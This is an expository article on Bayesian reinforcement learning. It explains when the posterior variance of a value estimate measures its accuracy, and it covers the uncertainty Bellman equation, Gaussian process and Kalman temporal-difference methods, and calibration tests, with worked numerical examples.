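# Posterior variance of value estimates as a measure of accuracy in reinforcement learning

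## What does the posterior variance of a value estimate measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent might be a program that steers a robot or suggests products to online shoppers. It repeatedly observes its current state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, without knowing beforehand how its environment will respond. Many agents estimate how much reward will follow each state or action and use these estimates to choose their actions, so errors in the estimates lead to bad choices. A Bayesian agent represents what it knows as a probability distribution, so it can also give a variance for each estimate. This variance is an exact measure of the estimate's accuracy only under narrow conditions.

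### Values, and beliefs about values

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the rule may include chance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards that the agent actually collects from a given point on. It differs from run to run, because the environment and often the policy involve chance. The value is the expected return, that is, the average over all this chance. V(s) stands for the value of state s under a stated policy, and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give these definitions together with the Bellman equation, which ties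 the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E denotes the average over the policy's choices and the environment's randomness.

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of each environment by how probable that environment made the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one. The updated distribution is the posterior. Under a fixed policy, a state has one definite value in each possible environment, so a distribution over environments gives a distribution over values. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, define the posterior variance of V(s) as the variance of that distribution.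 *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how to sample from the same distribution by drawing an environment from the posterior, working out the distribution of returns in it, and averaging the returns. Each average is one draw from the agent's belief about the value, and many draws approximate the whole distribution.

### Lack of data and randomness of outcomes

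The averaging step in that recipe removes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcomes themselves that more data cannot reduce. It leaves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and can shrink as more is collected. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering, where it was used before machine learning adopted it.

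A one-step example shows how uncertainty about a value differs from variability in the return. Suppose an action either succeeds, with reward 1, or fails, with reward 0, and the episode then ends. The return is this single reward, and the action's value is its success rate. Before the first try, the agent considered every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. This is the uniform prior, or Beta(1,1), a member of the Beta family of distributions, which is a standard choice for an unknown proportion. The agent then tried the action ten times and succeeded seven times. Each success adds 1 to the first number and each failure adds 1 to the second, so the agent's belief is now Beta(8,4), which has mean 0.67 and standard deviation (the square root of the variance) 0.13. The outcome of the next try has a standard deviation of 0.47, because it can only be 0 or 1.

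After 700 successes in 1,000 tries, the belief about the success rate is much narrower, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The standard deviation of a single outcome has barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.46. The agent now knows the action's value quite precisely but can predict the next result hardly better than before.

Strictly, the 0.47 includes both kinds of uncertainty. Its square is 0.222, of which 0.205 is the noise the agent expects in the outcome and 0.017 is the posterior variance of the success rate. Because most of the variance is noise, a single return is a poor check on a value estimate. Evaluators usually compare the estimate with a Monte Carlo value, which is the average of many returns from the same starting point. In this example, averaging about 120 returns reduces the noise variance to a tenth of the posterior variance.

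A wide spread of returns does not mean that a value estimate is poor. Distributional reinforcement learning, a family of methods that predict the whole distribution of returns, models aleatoric uncertainty, so Luis and colleagues distinguish their quantity from what it models. An agent could predict the distribution of a lottery's payouts perfectly and have no doubt about the value of a ticket, even though the payouts have a huge variance.

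### The variance as an expected squared error

The case for reading posterior variance as accuracy rests on a short piece of algebra. Let θ be the true value, D the data, θ̄ the posterior mean, and m any estimate the agent might report. The error of m splits into two parts:

θ − m = (θ − θ̄) + (θ̄ − m)

Squaring gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(θ − θ̄)(θ̄ − m). Now average over the posterior. The square of the first part becomes the posterior variance, by definition. The cross term vanishes, because θ − θ̄ averages to zero and θ̄ − m is a fixed number once the data are in. What remains is

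E[(θ − m)² | D] = Var(θ | D) + (m − θ̄)²

If the agent reports the posterior mean, the posterior variance equals the expected squared error of the estimate. Any other estimate has a larger expected squared error, by the squared distance between it and the posterior mean. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) derives the same result for predictions of noisy outcomes, where the posterior mean is the best prediction under squared loss and its expected error exceeds the unavoidable noise by the posterior variance.

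In the example, an agent that reports the raw success frequency, 0.70, instead of the posterior mean increases its expected squared error only slightly, from 0.0171 to 0.0182. An agent that reports 0.90 has an expected squared error of 0.0715, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.27. The posterior variance is 0.0171 for both agents because it depends on the data and the prior, not on the reported estimate. An agent with a bad estimate can therefore report a correct posterior standard deviation of 0.13 even though its typical error is about twice as large.

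Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, call the added term the deployment gap and extend the decomposition to other measures of loss. They also distinguish the reference posterior, which exact inference would yield from the true prior and the true model, from the posterior that the learning method produces. The algebra above treats the two as one, but the identity holds for the reference posterior. The variance an agent reports comes from its own posterior, and it need not equal the expected error unless the prior, the model and the calculation are all correct. Misspecification, where no model the agent considers is the true one, is one reason the variance and the error can differ.

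To test how far practical methods fall short, Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial targets from known priors, so that they could calculate the reference posterior. They then compared the epistemic uncertainty estimates of 17 methods with the true expected error. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 across methods. Every method's estimates tracked the reference posterior variance more closely than they tracked the expected error, so they largely failed to capture the deployment gap. These were ordinary regression problems, where the training targets are noisy versions of the quantity to be predicted. An agent that learns values often trains on targets built partly from its own estimates, so there is little reason to expect higher correlations there.

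### An average over environments

Even when all the assumptions are correct, the identity holds only on average. Suppose an agent tries the action ten times in each of a very large number of environments, whose success rates are drawn from the uniform prior. Among the environments where it sees seven successes, the mean squared distance between the true success rate and 0.67 is 0.017. But an actual agent is in only one of these environments. Its squared error is zero if the true rate there is two thirds, and 0.071, about four times the variance, if the true rate is 0.40. The agent reports the same variance in both cases because it has the same data.

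Paplhám and colleagues describe this as the difference between realized and expected error, and a better measure would not remove it. A learner with very little data can estimate a value correctly by luck. As Wizgall and colleagues point out, the learner cannot detect when this has happened, and a measure that indicated certainty in such a case would be misleading. Because of this mismatch, one environment can neither confirm nor refute a stated variance for a single value.

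*Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters* proves that Bayesian intervals also have their stated coverage on average over the prior (coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true quantity). *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to statistical practice, adds that this holds "not for any single parameter value". In the ten-try example, suppose the agent reports the central 90% interval of its posterior. Averaged over the uniform prior, the interval contains the true success rate exactly 90% of the time. It does so 89% of the time if the true rate is 0.5, and 97% if the true rate is 0.8. If the true rate is 0.999, it never does, because even ten successes in ten tries produce an interval that stops at 0.995. The average is still 90% because such extreme rates are rare under a uniform prior, and coverage above 90% at more common rates makes up for them.

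This limits how useful the guarantee is to a particular user. Designers of agents usually have one environment and choose a prior for convenience, rather than drawing environments from a prior. The variance then describes the typical error across a population of environments that may not include the real one.

### Testing a stated uncertainty

Researchers can't easily check directly whether the prior, the model and the calculation are correct, so they test the variance, or the signal used in its place, against outcomes. They use several tests, some much stricter than others.

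The least demanding test checks whether the signal is higher in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) apply it to value estimates in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*. They gathered data with a partly trained policy on a simulated task, swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. They then labelled a set of states as familiar or unfamiliar by how densely the policy visited the area around each one, and checked whether the stated uncertainty was higher in the unfamiliar states.

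Novelty and error are different, though. An agent can know that a room contains no reward without ever having entered it. Paplhám and colleagues show formally that the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs compares how common an input is in two populations and does not use the size of the prediction error. They ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of images with about fifty human labels each, once by how well the uncertainty identified reducible error and once by how well it detected foreign images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the foreign images resembled the familiar ones and 0.04 when they did not.

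Wizgall and colleagues found that even the detection score depends heavily on the choice of unfamiliar inputs. They trained methods on white wines and tested whether they could flag red ones. The best methods reached an AUROC of 0.98, but so did distance from the training data. When they matched the red and white wines for distance, the scores fell to between 0.42 and 0.67. The two methods that had tracked the true uncertainty best in the main benchmark scored 0.53 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

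A more relevant test correlates the stated uncertainty with the absolute error across many states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues do this too, with Monte Carlo values as the reference. It is hard to know what correlation to expect, because a standard deviation describes the spread of possible errors, and a single error drawn from a wide distribution can easily be small. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, simulated errors from uncertainties that were correct by construction and got a rank correlation of only 0.55. It dropped to 0.31 when the largest uncertainty was just three times the smallest, which they consider realistic for their chemical data. If the uncertainty is the same everywhere, there is nothing to rank. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, scored the true distribution of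 a dataset with constant noise and got a correlation of 0.0076.

Rasmussen and colleagues sensibly suggest drawing artificial errors from the stated uncertainties and using the correlation between the two as the benchmark. The observed correlation for one of their models was only 0.14, but perfect uncertainties with the same spread would have given only 0.21.

Neither of these tests notices the scale of the signal. Coverage does. If the agent states 90% intervals, about 90% of them should contain the true value, and calibration is the general name for this agreement between stated uncertainty and measured error. (*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from 2025, uses the word for something else, namely whether the value predictions themselves are right on average among states with similar predictions.) When a simulator is available there is a thorough way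 to check it, which Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, set out step by step:

1. Draw a true parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate data from it.
3. Compute the posterior from the data.
4. Record where the true parameter falls among draws from that posterior.

Over many repetitions, the recorded positions should spread evenly from the bottom of the posterior to the top. A similar but less strict check is that the error divided by the stated standard deviation should have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When Cai and colleagues deliberately made a correct posterior three times too narrow, the standard deviation of this ratio was 3.08.

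The tests can give conflicting results. For example, suppose half of an agent's states are familiar and half unfamiliar, and its value errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in the familiar states and 4 in the unfamiliar ones.

| Stated standard deviation (familiar / unfamiliar) | AUROC | Correlation with absolute error | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 1 / 4 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 90% |
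| Three times too small: 0.33 / 1.33 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 42% |
| Constant: 3.1 / 3.1 | 0.5 | none | 90% |

Dividing every uncertainty by three doesn't change how the states rank, so the AUROC and the correlation stay the same, but more than half of the intervals miss the true value. The constant signal has perfect coverage overall but doesn't indicate which states to distrust. Its intervals contain the true value in nearly all familiar states and in 80% of unfamiliar ones, and these deviations from the target coverage cancel out.

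This kind of cancellation can be hard to spot. Rasmussen and colleagues made errors 25% too large in one half of their simulated data and 20% too small in the other, and the usual measure of average calibration stayed close to perfect. Grouping the predictions by stated uncertainty and comparing each group's typical error with the stated figure revealed the problem. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) acknowledges that a constant signal can pass even the grouped comparison, because all the predictions then fall into one group. Coverage is therefore a stricter test of scale than correlation but a weaker test of discrimination, so a signal meant to measure accuracy needs to pass both.

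All of these tests take one state or action at a time, but decisions usually involve several. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, give an example with two agents that predict tosses of a coin. One is sure that the coin lands tails a third of the time. The other thinks that the coin always lands the same way, with probability one third that this is tails. Both give any single toss the same chance of tails, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, and the second gives it 1 in 3. They differ because the second agent has epistemic uncertainty and the first has none, which no test on single tosses can reveal. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for neural networks, found the same pattern in practice. Methods that performed similarly on single predictions performed differently when it scored ten predictions jointly.

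For values, the joint test concerns how the errors of different estimates are correlated. Suppose an agent estimates the value of action A to be one unit higher than that of action B, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the values has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the probability that A is better is 76%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, perhaps because both actions lead to the same poorly known region, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.32 and the probability is above 99.9%. Each action's variance and the coverage of its intervals are the same in both cases, even though the better action is much less certain when the errors are independent.

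## How is the variance calculated when it can be calculated exactly?

An agent can calculate the variance of a value exactly if it keeps an explicit probability distribution over what it doesn't know and the problem is simple enough for the algebra. It can hold beliefs about the environment and work out what they imply for values, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the model-based approach, or it can hold beliefs about the values themselves, which they call model-free. In both cases, the variance is exact only for the chosen prior and model, which may be wrong. A surprising outcome can raise the variance when the agent has beliefs about the environment, but not in the standard model of beliefs about values.

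### Beliefs about the environment

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent doesn't know how likely each next state is after a given action in a given state. The usual prior for these probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution from two outcomes to any number. It has one positive parameter α_j for each possible next state j, and the agent adds 1 to α_j whenever it sees a transition to j. If α₀ is the sum of these parameters, the probability of moving to j has posterior mean m_j = α_j/α₀ and posterior variance m_j(1 − m_j)/(α₀ + 1).

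For example, suppose an action leads to one of three states and the prior is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1). After six transitions to the first state, three to the second and one to the third, the belief is Dirichlet(7, 4, 2). The mean probabilities are 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15.

To turn these beliefs into beliefs about values, the agent can sample environments from the posterior, as described earlier. It doesn't have to simulate returns in each one, because the Bellman equations are linear under a fixed policy. With P for the matrix of transition probabilities and r for the list of expected rewards, they read

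V = r + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix. One solution gives the value of every state in the sampled environment. The variance across many sampled environments converges to the posterior variance, and this holds for any finite problem.

A few samples give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the posterior is close to normal, a variance calculated from N samples has a relative standard error of about √(2/(N − 1)), which is 71% for five samples and 10% for 200. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) uses five sampled environments by default in its experiments with finite state spaces. Solving 200 environments is easy when each has a few dozen states but slow when each has many thousands, because the computation a standard solver needs grows with the cube of the number of states. This is one reason to look for formulas that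 need less sampling.

### An approximation for small errors

Mannor and colleagues (2007), whose results Ghavamzadeh and colleagues summarise, treat the uncertainty about transitions as a small disturbance. Let P̄ be the posterior mean of the transition matrix and Δ the unknown error, so that P = P̄ + Δ. Let X = (I − γP̄)⁻¹, and let v = Xr be the values that the agent would calculate if P̄ were the truth. Then

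V = v + γXΔv + γ²XΔXΔv + …

The entry X(s, x) is the expected discounted number of visits to state x, starting from s. The term with one Δ averages to zero because Δ does, but the term with two Δs generally doesn't. So v is a biased estimate of the posterior mean value, and the average of the term with two Δs approximates the bias.

The main part of the variance comes from the term with one Δ. If the agent's beliefs about different states are independent, it is

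Var V(s) ≈ γ² Σₓ X(s, x)² · Var[Σₓ′ p(x′ | x) v(x′)]

Each state x contributes to the variance through the agent's uncertainty about the average value of what follows x, weighted by the square of the expected number of visits to x.

For a Dirichlet belief, this contribution is the variance of v across the next states, under the mean probabilities, divided by α₀ + 1. If the three next states in the example have values 10, 4 and 0, the contribution is 15.0/14 = 1.07. Uncertainty about transitions affects a value only if the next states differ in value, so if all three had the same value, the contribution would be zero, even though the agent would be just as unsure where the action leads.

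The approximation is good when the agent has plenty of data but poor when it has little, which is when the agent most needs a measure of accuracy. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step as long as it stays in a state, stays each time with unknown probability p, and earns nothing after it leaves. With γ = 0.9, the value is 1/(1 − 0.9p). If the belief about p is Beta(8,4), using the mean of p gives a value of 2.50. The bias correction raises this to 2.72, close to the true posterior mean of 2.75. The approximate variance is 0.54, about a third below the true 0.83. With a hundred times as much data in the same proportions, the approximate variance is within 1% of the true one.

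### The uncertainty Bellman equation

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) calculates uncertainty the way the ordinary Bellman equation calculates values. The uncertainty equation adds each state's local uncertainty to the uncertainty of the states that follow.

Assume for now that the agent knows the rewards. Let p(s′ | s) be the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, and let V̄ and p̄ be the posterior means of V and p.

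1. The Bellman equation says that V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s)V(s′). The known reward contributes no variance, and multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². Hence Var V(s) = γ² Var[Σ p(s′ | s)V(s′)].
2. Split each next value into its posterior mean and a deviation from it. The sum becomes Σ p(s′ | s)V̄(s′) + Σ p(s′ | s)[V(s′) − V̄(s′)].
3. Assume that the transition probabilities at s are independent of the next states' values. The two sums are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up.
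4. Call the variance of the first sum w(s). It is the agent's uncertainty about where it goes next, measured in units of value.
5. The second sum is an average of deviations, and its variance is the expected square of that average. The square of an average equals the average of the squares minus the variance among the things averaged. The expected average of the squares is Σ p̄(s′ | s) Var V(s′). Call the part to subtract g(s). It is the expected variance, across next states, of V(s′) − V̄(s′).

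Putting the pieces together gives

Var V(s) = γ²[w(s) − g(s)] + γ² Σ p̄(s′ | s) Var V(s′)

This has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation, with w(s) − g(s) as the reward and γ² as the discount factor, so an agent can solve it with the same methods that it uses for values. Because the discount is squared, the weight on the uncertainty of future states falls quickly with distance. With γ = 0.9, the variance of a state ten steps ahead has a weight of only 0.12. Luis and colleagues show that if the agent is also unsure about the rewards, the variance of the expected reward at s is added to the right-hand side.

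The published versions of the equation differ in the local term. O'Donoghue and colleagues use a quantity that is never smaller than w(s), namely

Q_max² Σ Var p(s′ | s) / p̄(s′ | s)

where Q_max is the largest absolute value that any state or action could have. They leave out g(s), which is never negative, so their solution is an upper bound on the variance. Their local term is easy to calculate from visit counts, but it is very loose. For a Dirichlet belief with K possible next states, it equals Q_max²(K − 1)/(α₀ + 1). It is therefore the same whether the next states have very different values or identical ones. In the three-state example with Q_max = 10, it is 14.3, compared with 1.07 for w(s).

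Zhou, Li and Wang (2020) tightened the bound by using w(s) itself, but still left out g(s). Luis and colleagues then derived the equation with both terms and proved that its solution is the posterior variance, under the same assumptions as the earlier work.

All of these versions add up variances, whereas many older exploration methods add up something proportional to standard deviations. O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions whose values are equally uncertain. One action gives a single noisy reward with variance σ², and the other starts a chain of H steps, each with an independent reward of variance σ²/H. After n tries of each, the variance of either value is σ²/n, and the uncertainty Bellman equation gives exactly this result. Adding up the standard deviations instead gives σ√(H/n) for the chain, which is √H times the true standard deviation, or more than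 three times for a chain of ten steps.

### A worked example with a negative local term

Luis and colleagues test the equations on a small example with two unknown probabilities, δ (equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.7) and β (equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.5). The following undiscounted chain reproduces their published variances. From the start state s₀, the agent moves to s₂ with probability δ and otherwise to a state worth nothing. From s₂, it moves to a state worth 100 with probability β and otherwise gets nothing.

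There are only four possible environments, so the variance is easy to calculate directly. The value of s₂ is 100β, which is 40 or 50, with mean 45 and variance 25. The value of s₀ is 100δβ, which is 24, 28, 30 or 35. The variance of these four values is 15.7, which the recursion should reproduce.

In the table, the first row uses Q_max = 100, the highest value possible in this chain.

| Version | Local term at s₀ | Local term at s₂ | Variance at s₀ | Standard deviation at s₀ |
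|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donoghue and colleagues | 109.9 | 101.0 | 175.5 | 13.2 |
| Zhou, Li and Wang | 5.1 | 25.0 | 21.3 | 4.6 |
| Luis and colleagues | −0.6 | 25.0 | 15.7 | 4.0 |

The agent is certain of the values that follow s₂, so g(s₂) is zero and the bound of Zhou, Li and Wang is exact there. At s₀, the bound is 36% too high.

The local uncertainty can be negative because the recursion gives the variance at s₂ too much weight. It multiplies that variance by the mean probability of reaching s₂, which gives 0.65 × 25 = 16.25, already more than the correct total of 15.7. In any one environment, the value of s₀ is δ times the value of s₂, so an error at s₂ is multiplied by δ and its square by δ². The mean of δ² is 0.425, so s₂ should contribute only 10.6. The uncertainty about δ contributes the other 5.1. The local term has to include this 5.1 and cancel the excess from s₂, which is about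 5.6, so it is negative.

(The approximation by Mannor and colleagues gives 15.6 for this chain. It uses squared visit counts, 0.65² = 0.42 for s₂, so it doesn't have the problem with the weights.)

The overestimate can be much larger than 36%. Suppose a state leads to ten others with known, equal probabilities, and the values of these ten are independently uncertain with variance 25. Without discounting, the state's own value is the average of the ten, so its variance is 2.5. Since the transition probabilities are known, w(s) is zero, and the bound of Zhou, Li and Wang gives 25, ten times the true variance. In the exact equation, the local term is −22.5. The bound is tight if both the environment and the policy are deterministic, because there is then only one next state.

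Now suppose that the ten states all lead to the same poorly known region, so their values are wrong by the same amount. The errors no longer cancel, and the correct variance is 25, even though the ten individual variances are the same as before. So g(s) depends on how the errors at different next states are correlated, and an agent can't calculate it from the variances alone.

In practice, Luis and colleagues estimate the local terms from sampled environments. Their method solves N + 2 Bellman equations for N samples, whereas taking the variance directly across the samples requires N + 1. An agent that runs the exact recursion this way has already calculated the samples' value functions, so it could take their variance directly. However, the recursion may make better use of a small sample. Luis and colleagues found that how well agents explored depended less on the number of samples with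 the recursion than with the direct variance, and they suggest that this is because the local terms are typically small.

### What the assumptions exclude

Step 3 of the derivation needs the transition probabilities at a state to be independent of the values of the next states. Two assumptions guarantee this.

One condition for calculating the variance exactly is that beliefs about transitions in different states are independent, so experience in one state doesn't change the agent's beliefs about any other. Luis and colleagues note in the longer version of their work that separate Dirichlet beliefs for each state and action satisfy this condition. The condition rules out generalising between states, although a robot that slips on one patch of wet floor should expect to slip on others. An agent that represents the environment with a neural network links its beliefs about different states whether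 or not the designer intends it.

Such links can make the variance larger than the recursion gives. Suppose an agent must pass two gates to earn 100, and each gate's probability of opening is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. If the probabilities are independent, the value at the first gate has a variance of 51, and the upper bound of Zhou, Li and Wang is 75. If both gates have the same mechanism, and so the same unknown probability, the value is either 16 or 36 and its variance is 100, which exceeds the bound.

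The other assumption is that the agent never visits a state twice in one episode, which excludes every environment where the agent can wait, go back or walk in a circle. Loops are a problem because if a path from s′ can lead back to s, the value of s′ depends on the transition probabilities at s, so the two aren't independent.

O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that any problem with a fixed number of steps H can meet this condition if the designer replaces each state with H copies, one per time step, because the agent then can't return to an earlier copy. Luis and colleagues therefore call the assumption non-restrictive, but this seems too generous because the transition probabilities in most environments don't depend on the time step. All the copies of a state then share the same unknown probabilities, so the agent's beliefs about them are no longer independent if it pools its data across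 copies. The agent could learn about each copy separately, but it would then ignore most of the relevant data.

Even the standard implementation violates the assumption that no state is visited twice, because a Dirichlet prior over all states gives some probability to returning to any earlier state. The exact equation can then return a negative variance. Luis and colleagues replace negative local terms with zero, which gives a result between the solution of the exact equation and the bound of Zhou, Li and Wang. When the assumptions fail, though, the true variance is not guaranteed to lie between those two values.

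The equation is therefore exact only for a narrow class of problems. Sampling environments and solving each one requires neither assumption, and when the number of states is small enough, it remains the safest way to compute the variance implied by the prior and the data.

### Beliefs about the values themselves

Keeping a distribution over whole environments is impractical when there are very many states, or when states are continuous, like the position of a robot arm. In *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005) instead put the prior directly on the value function, extending their 2003 method. The prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The designer specifies it with a kernel k(x, x′), the prior covariance between the values of states x and x′. If the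 kernel is large for two similar states, what the agent learns about one also informs its estimate of the other.

The agent never observes values, only rewards, so the model has to connect the two. Write the return from a state as its value plus a random remainder with mean zero, D(x) = V(x) + ΔV(x). The return also equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Combining these facts and rearranging gives

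r = V(x) − γV(x′) + N, with N = ΔV(x) − γΔV(x′)

Each reward is therefore a noisy measurement of the difference between two successive values. Learning from such differences is called temporal difference learning, which gives Gaussian process temporal difference learning part of its name.

A single difference doesn't determine either value. Suppose the values of two states have independent priors with variance 1, γ = 0.9, and the noise is negligible. Observing one transition from the first state to the second reduces the variance of the first value to 0.45 and that of the second to 0.55. If the agent then observes the second state's reward at the end of the episode, both variances fall to zero, because the last reward determines the second value, and the difference then determines the first.

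For a whole trajectory, collect the rewards in a list **r** and let H be the matrix that turns the list of visited states' values into discounted differences. Each row of H contains a 1 and a −γ next to each other, and zeros elsewhere. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of visited states, Σ the covariance matrix of the noise, and **k**(x) the list of kernel values between a state x and the visited states. The prior and the noise are both normal, so the posterior is normal too, with mean and variance

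V̂(x) = **k**(x)ᵀHᵀ(HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹**r**

Var V(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀHᵀ(HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹H**k**(x)

The variance starts from its prior level, k(x, x), and the second term subtracts what the agent has learned from states that resemble x.

The formulas are exact for the model, but the model simplifies the noise. Engel and colleagues' original version treated the noise on successive rewards as independent, which they acknowledge is strictly correct only if transitions are deterministic. Their 2005 version allows random transitions and assumes instead that the remainders ΔV at different time steps are independent. The noise terms on neighbouring rewards are then correlated because they share a remainder.

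With this change, learning from complete episodes is equivalent to treating each return as a separate noisy measurement of the value of the state where it began. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Methods*, a longer account of the method by Engel, Mannor and Meir, calls the assumption that these measurements are separate "clearly incorrect" for agents that learn as they go, because the returns from consecutive states share nearly all of their rewards.

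This can make the variance far too small. In a corridor of ten similar states that leads to one random prize, with γ close to 1, a single episode produces ten returns that are all nearly equal to the prize. If the states are nearly identical under the kernel, the model treats these returns as ten independent measurements of the same value. The resulting variance is about a tenth of what one draw of the prize justifies, so the standard deviation is about three times too small.

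The method also slows down as the run gets longer, since the exact update at step t takes time proportional to t². To limit this, Engel and colleagues keep a small set of representative states. They add a new state to the set only if knowing all the representatives' values would still leave its value uncertain by more than a chosen threshold. This makes the method usable on long runs but introduces a small approximation error.

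### Why a surprise can't raise the Gaussian process variance

The rewards **r** appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. The variance depends only on which states the agent visited, their order, and the kernel, noise and discount factor set by the designer. If these settings are fixed, the agent could calculate the variance after a planned trajectory before collecting any rewards.

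The simplest case shows the consequence. Suppose an agent visits a state ten times, and each time the episode ends there with a reward. The prior for the state's value has mean 0 and variance 100, and the designer has set the noise variance to 1. After n visits, the posterior variance is 1/(1/100 + n/1), which is 0.10 for ten visits, so the standard deviation is 0.32. Three different records of rewards give this same result:

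| Rewards | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards of 5 | 5.0 | 0.32 |
| Five rewards of 0 and five of 10 | 5.0 | 0.32 |
| Nine rewards of 5, then one of 50 | 9.5 | 0.32 |

In the second row, the rewards vary far more than the designer assumed. The usual standard error of their average is 1.7, five times the stated posterior standard deviation. In the third row, the last reward moves the estimate by 4.5, about fourteen posterior standard deviations. A statistician would conclude that something was wrong with the model, but the stated uncertainty still falls after the tenth visit, by as much as it would have if the reward had been 5.

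An agent's uncertainty about its environment can depend on the outcomes it has seen, and not only on how many there were. If an agent starts with a uniform prior and succeeds in ten tries out of ten, its belief about the success rate is Beta(11,1), with a standard deviation of 0.077. If the eleventh try fails, the belief becomes Beta(11,2) and the standard deviation rises to 0.096, despite the extra data. This seems right, because the failure was surprising. Whether outcomes affect the variance depends on the model, not on whether the belief is about the environment or about values. For example, if an agent learns an expected reward with a normal prior and a fixed noise level, its uncertainty about that reward depends only on the number of visits.

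The overall scale of the variance also depends on the designer's settings. If the designer multiplies both the kernel and the noise covariance by 100, the changes cancel in the formula for the mean, but the variance becomes 100 times larger. Two agents can therefore make identical value estimates, with identical errors, while one has a standard deviation of 0.32 and the other 3.2. The update corrects neither standard deviation, so the calculation determines only how uncertain one state is relative to another.

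Designers can estimate the kernel and the noise level from the rewards, in which case the rewards do affect the variance. For the second record in the table, the fitted noise variance would be close to 28 instead of 1, and the standard deviation would rise to a sensible 1.7. However, Engel and colleagues simplify their model by using one noise level for all states. A surprise in one state would then raise the variance in every state, including those where the predictions have been good. Their model allows a separate noise level for each state, but the agent would need enough data in each state to estimate it.

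### Kalman temporal differences

Geist and Pietquin (2010), in *Kalman Temporal Differences*, reach almost the same variance from a different starting point. A Kalman filter is a method for tracking a hidden, changing quantity through noisy measurements, such as an aircraft's position through radar readings. Here the hidden quantity is θ, the list of parameters that define the value function, and the measurements are rewards. The model has two equations:

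θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ

rᵢ = V_θ(sᵢ) − γV_θ(sᵢ₊₁) + nᵢ

In the first, the parameters may drift by a random amount vᵢ at each step, which lets the agent follow values that change, for instance because its policy is improving. In the second, the reward is again a noisy difference of successive values.

The agent keeps a mean θ̂ and a covariance matrix P for the parameters. Suppose that the value is a weighted sum of features, V_θ(s) = φ(s)ᵀθ, and let h = φ(sᵢ) − γφ(sᵢ₊₁). After each transition, the agent does the following:

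1. It adds the covariance of the drift to P.
2. It predicts the reward as hᵀθ̂.
3. It calculates a gain, Ph/(hᵀPh + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise nᵢ.
4. It moves θ̂ by the gain times the difference between the actual and the predicted reward.
5. It subtracts PhhᵀP/(hᵀPh + σ²) from P.

The variance of a state's value is then φ(s)ᵀPφ(s). The reward enters only in step 4, which changes the mean but not P, so the variance is the same whether or not the reward is surprising. Geist and Pietquin show that with weighted features and no drift, their algorithm is identical to the Gaussian process method in its parametric form. They describe the resulting variance as "an indirect and generalized counting of the number of visits".

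Drift makes the variance grow again over time, which can be useful if old data become less relevant. But the designer chooses the amount of drift beforehand. In their experiments, Geist and Pietquin set it to a small fraction of the current P, so the variance grows at the same rate however accurate the agent's recent predictions were.

The Kalman version can also handle value functions that aren't weighted sums of features, such as neural networks. The agent picks 2p + 1 parameter settings around its current estimate, where p is the number of parameters, and calculates a predicted reward for each. It uses the spread of these predictions in place of hᵀPh. Rewards can then influence the variance, because they move θ̂ and the spread may differ at the new value. This is a side effect of the function's curvature, so a large prediction error can lower the variance as well as raise it.

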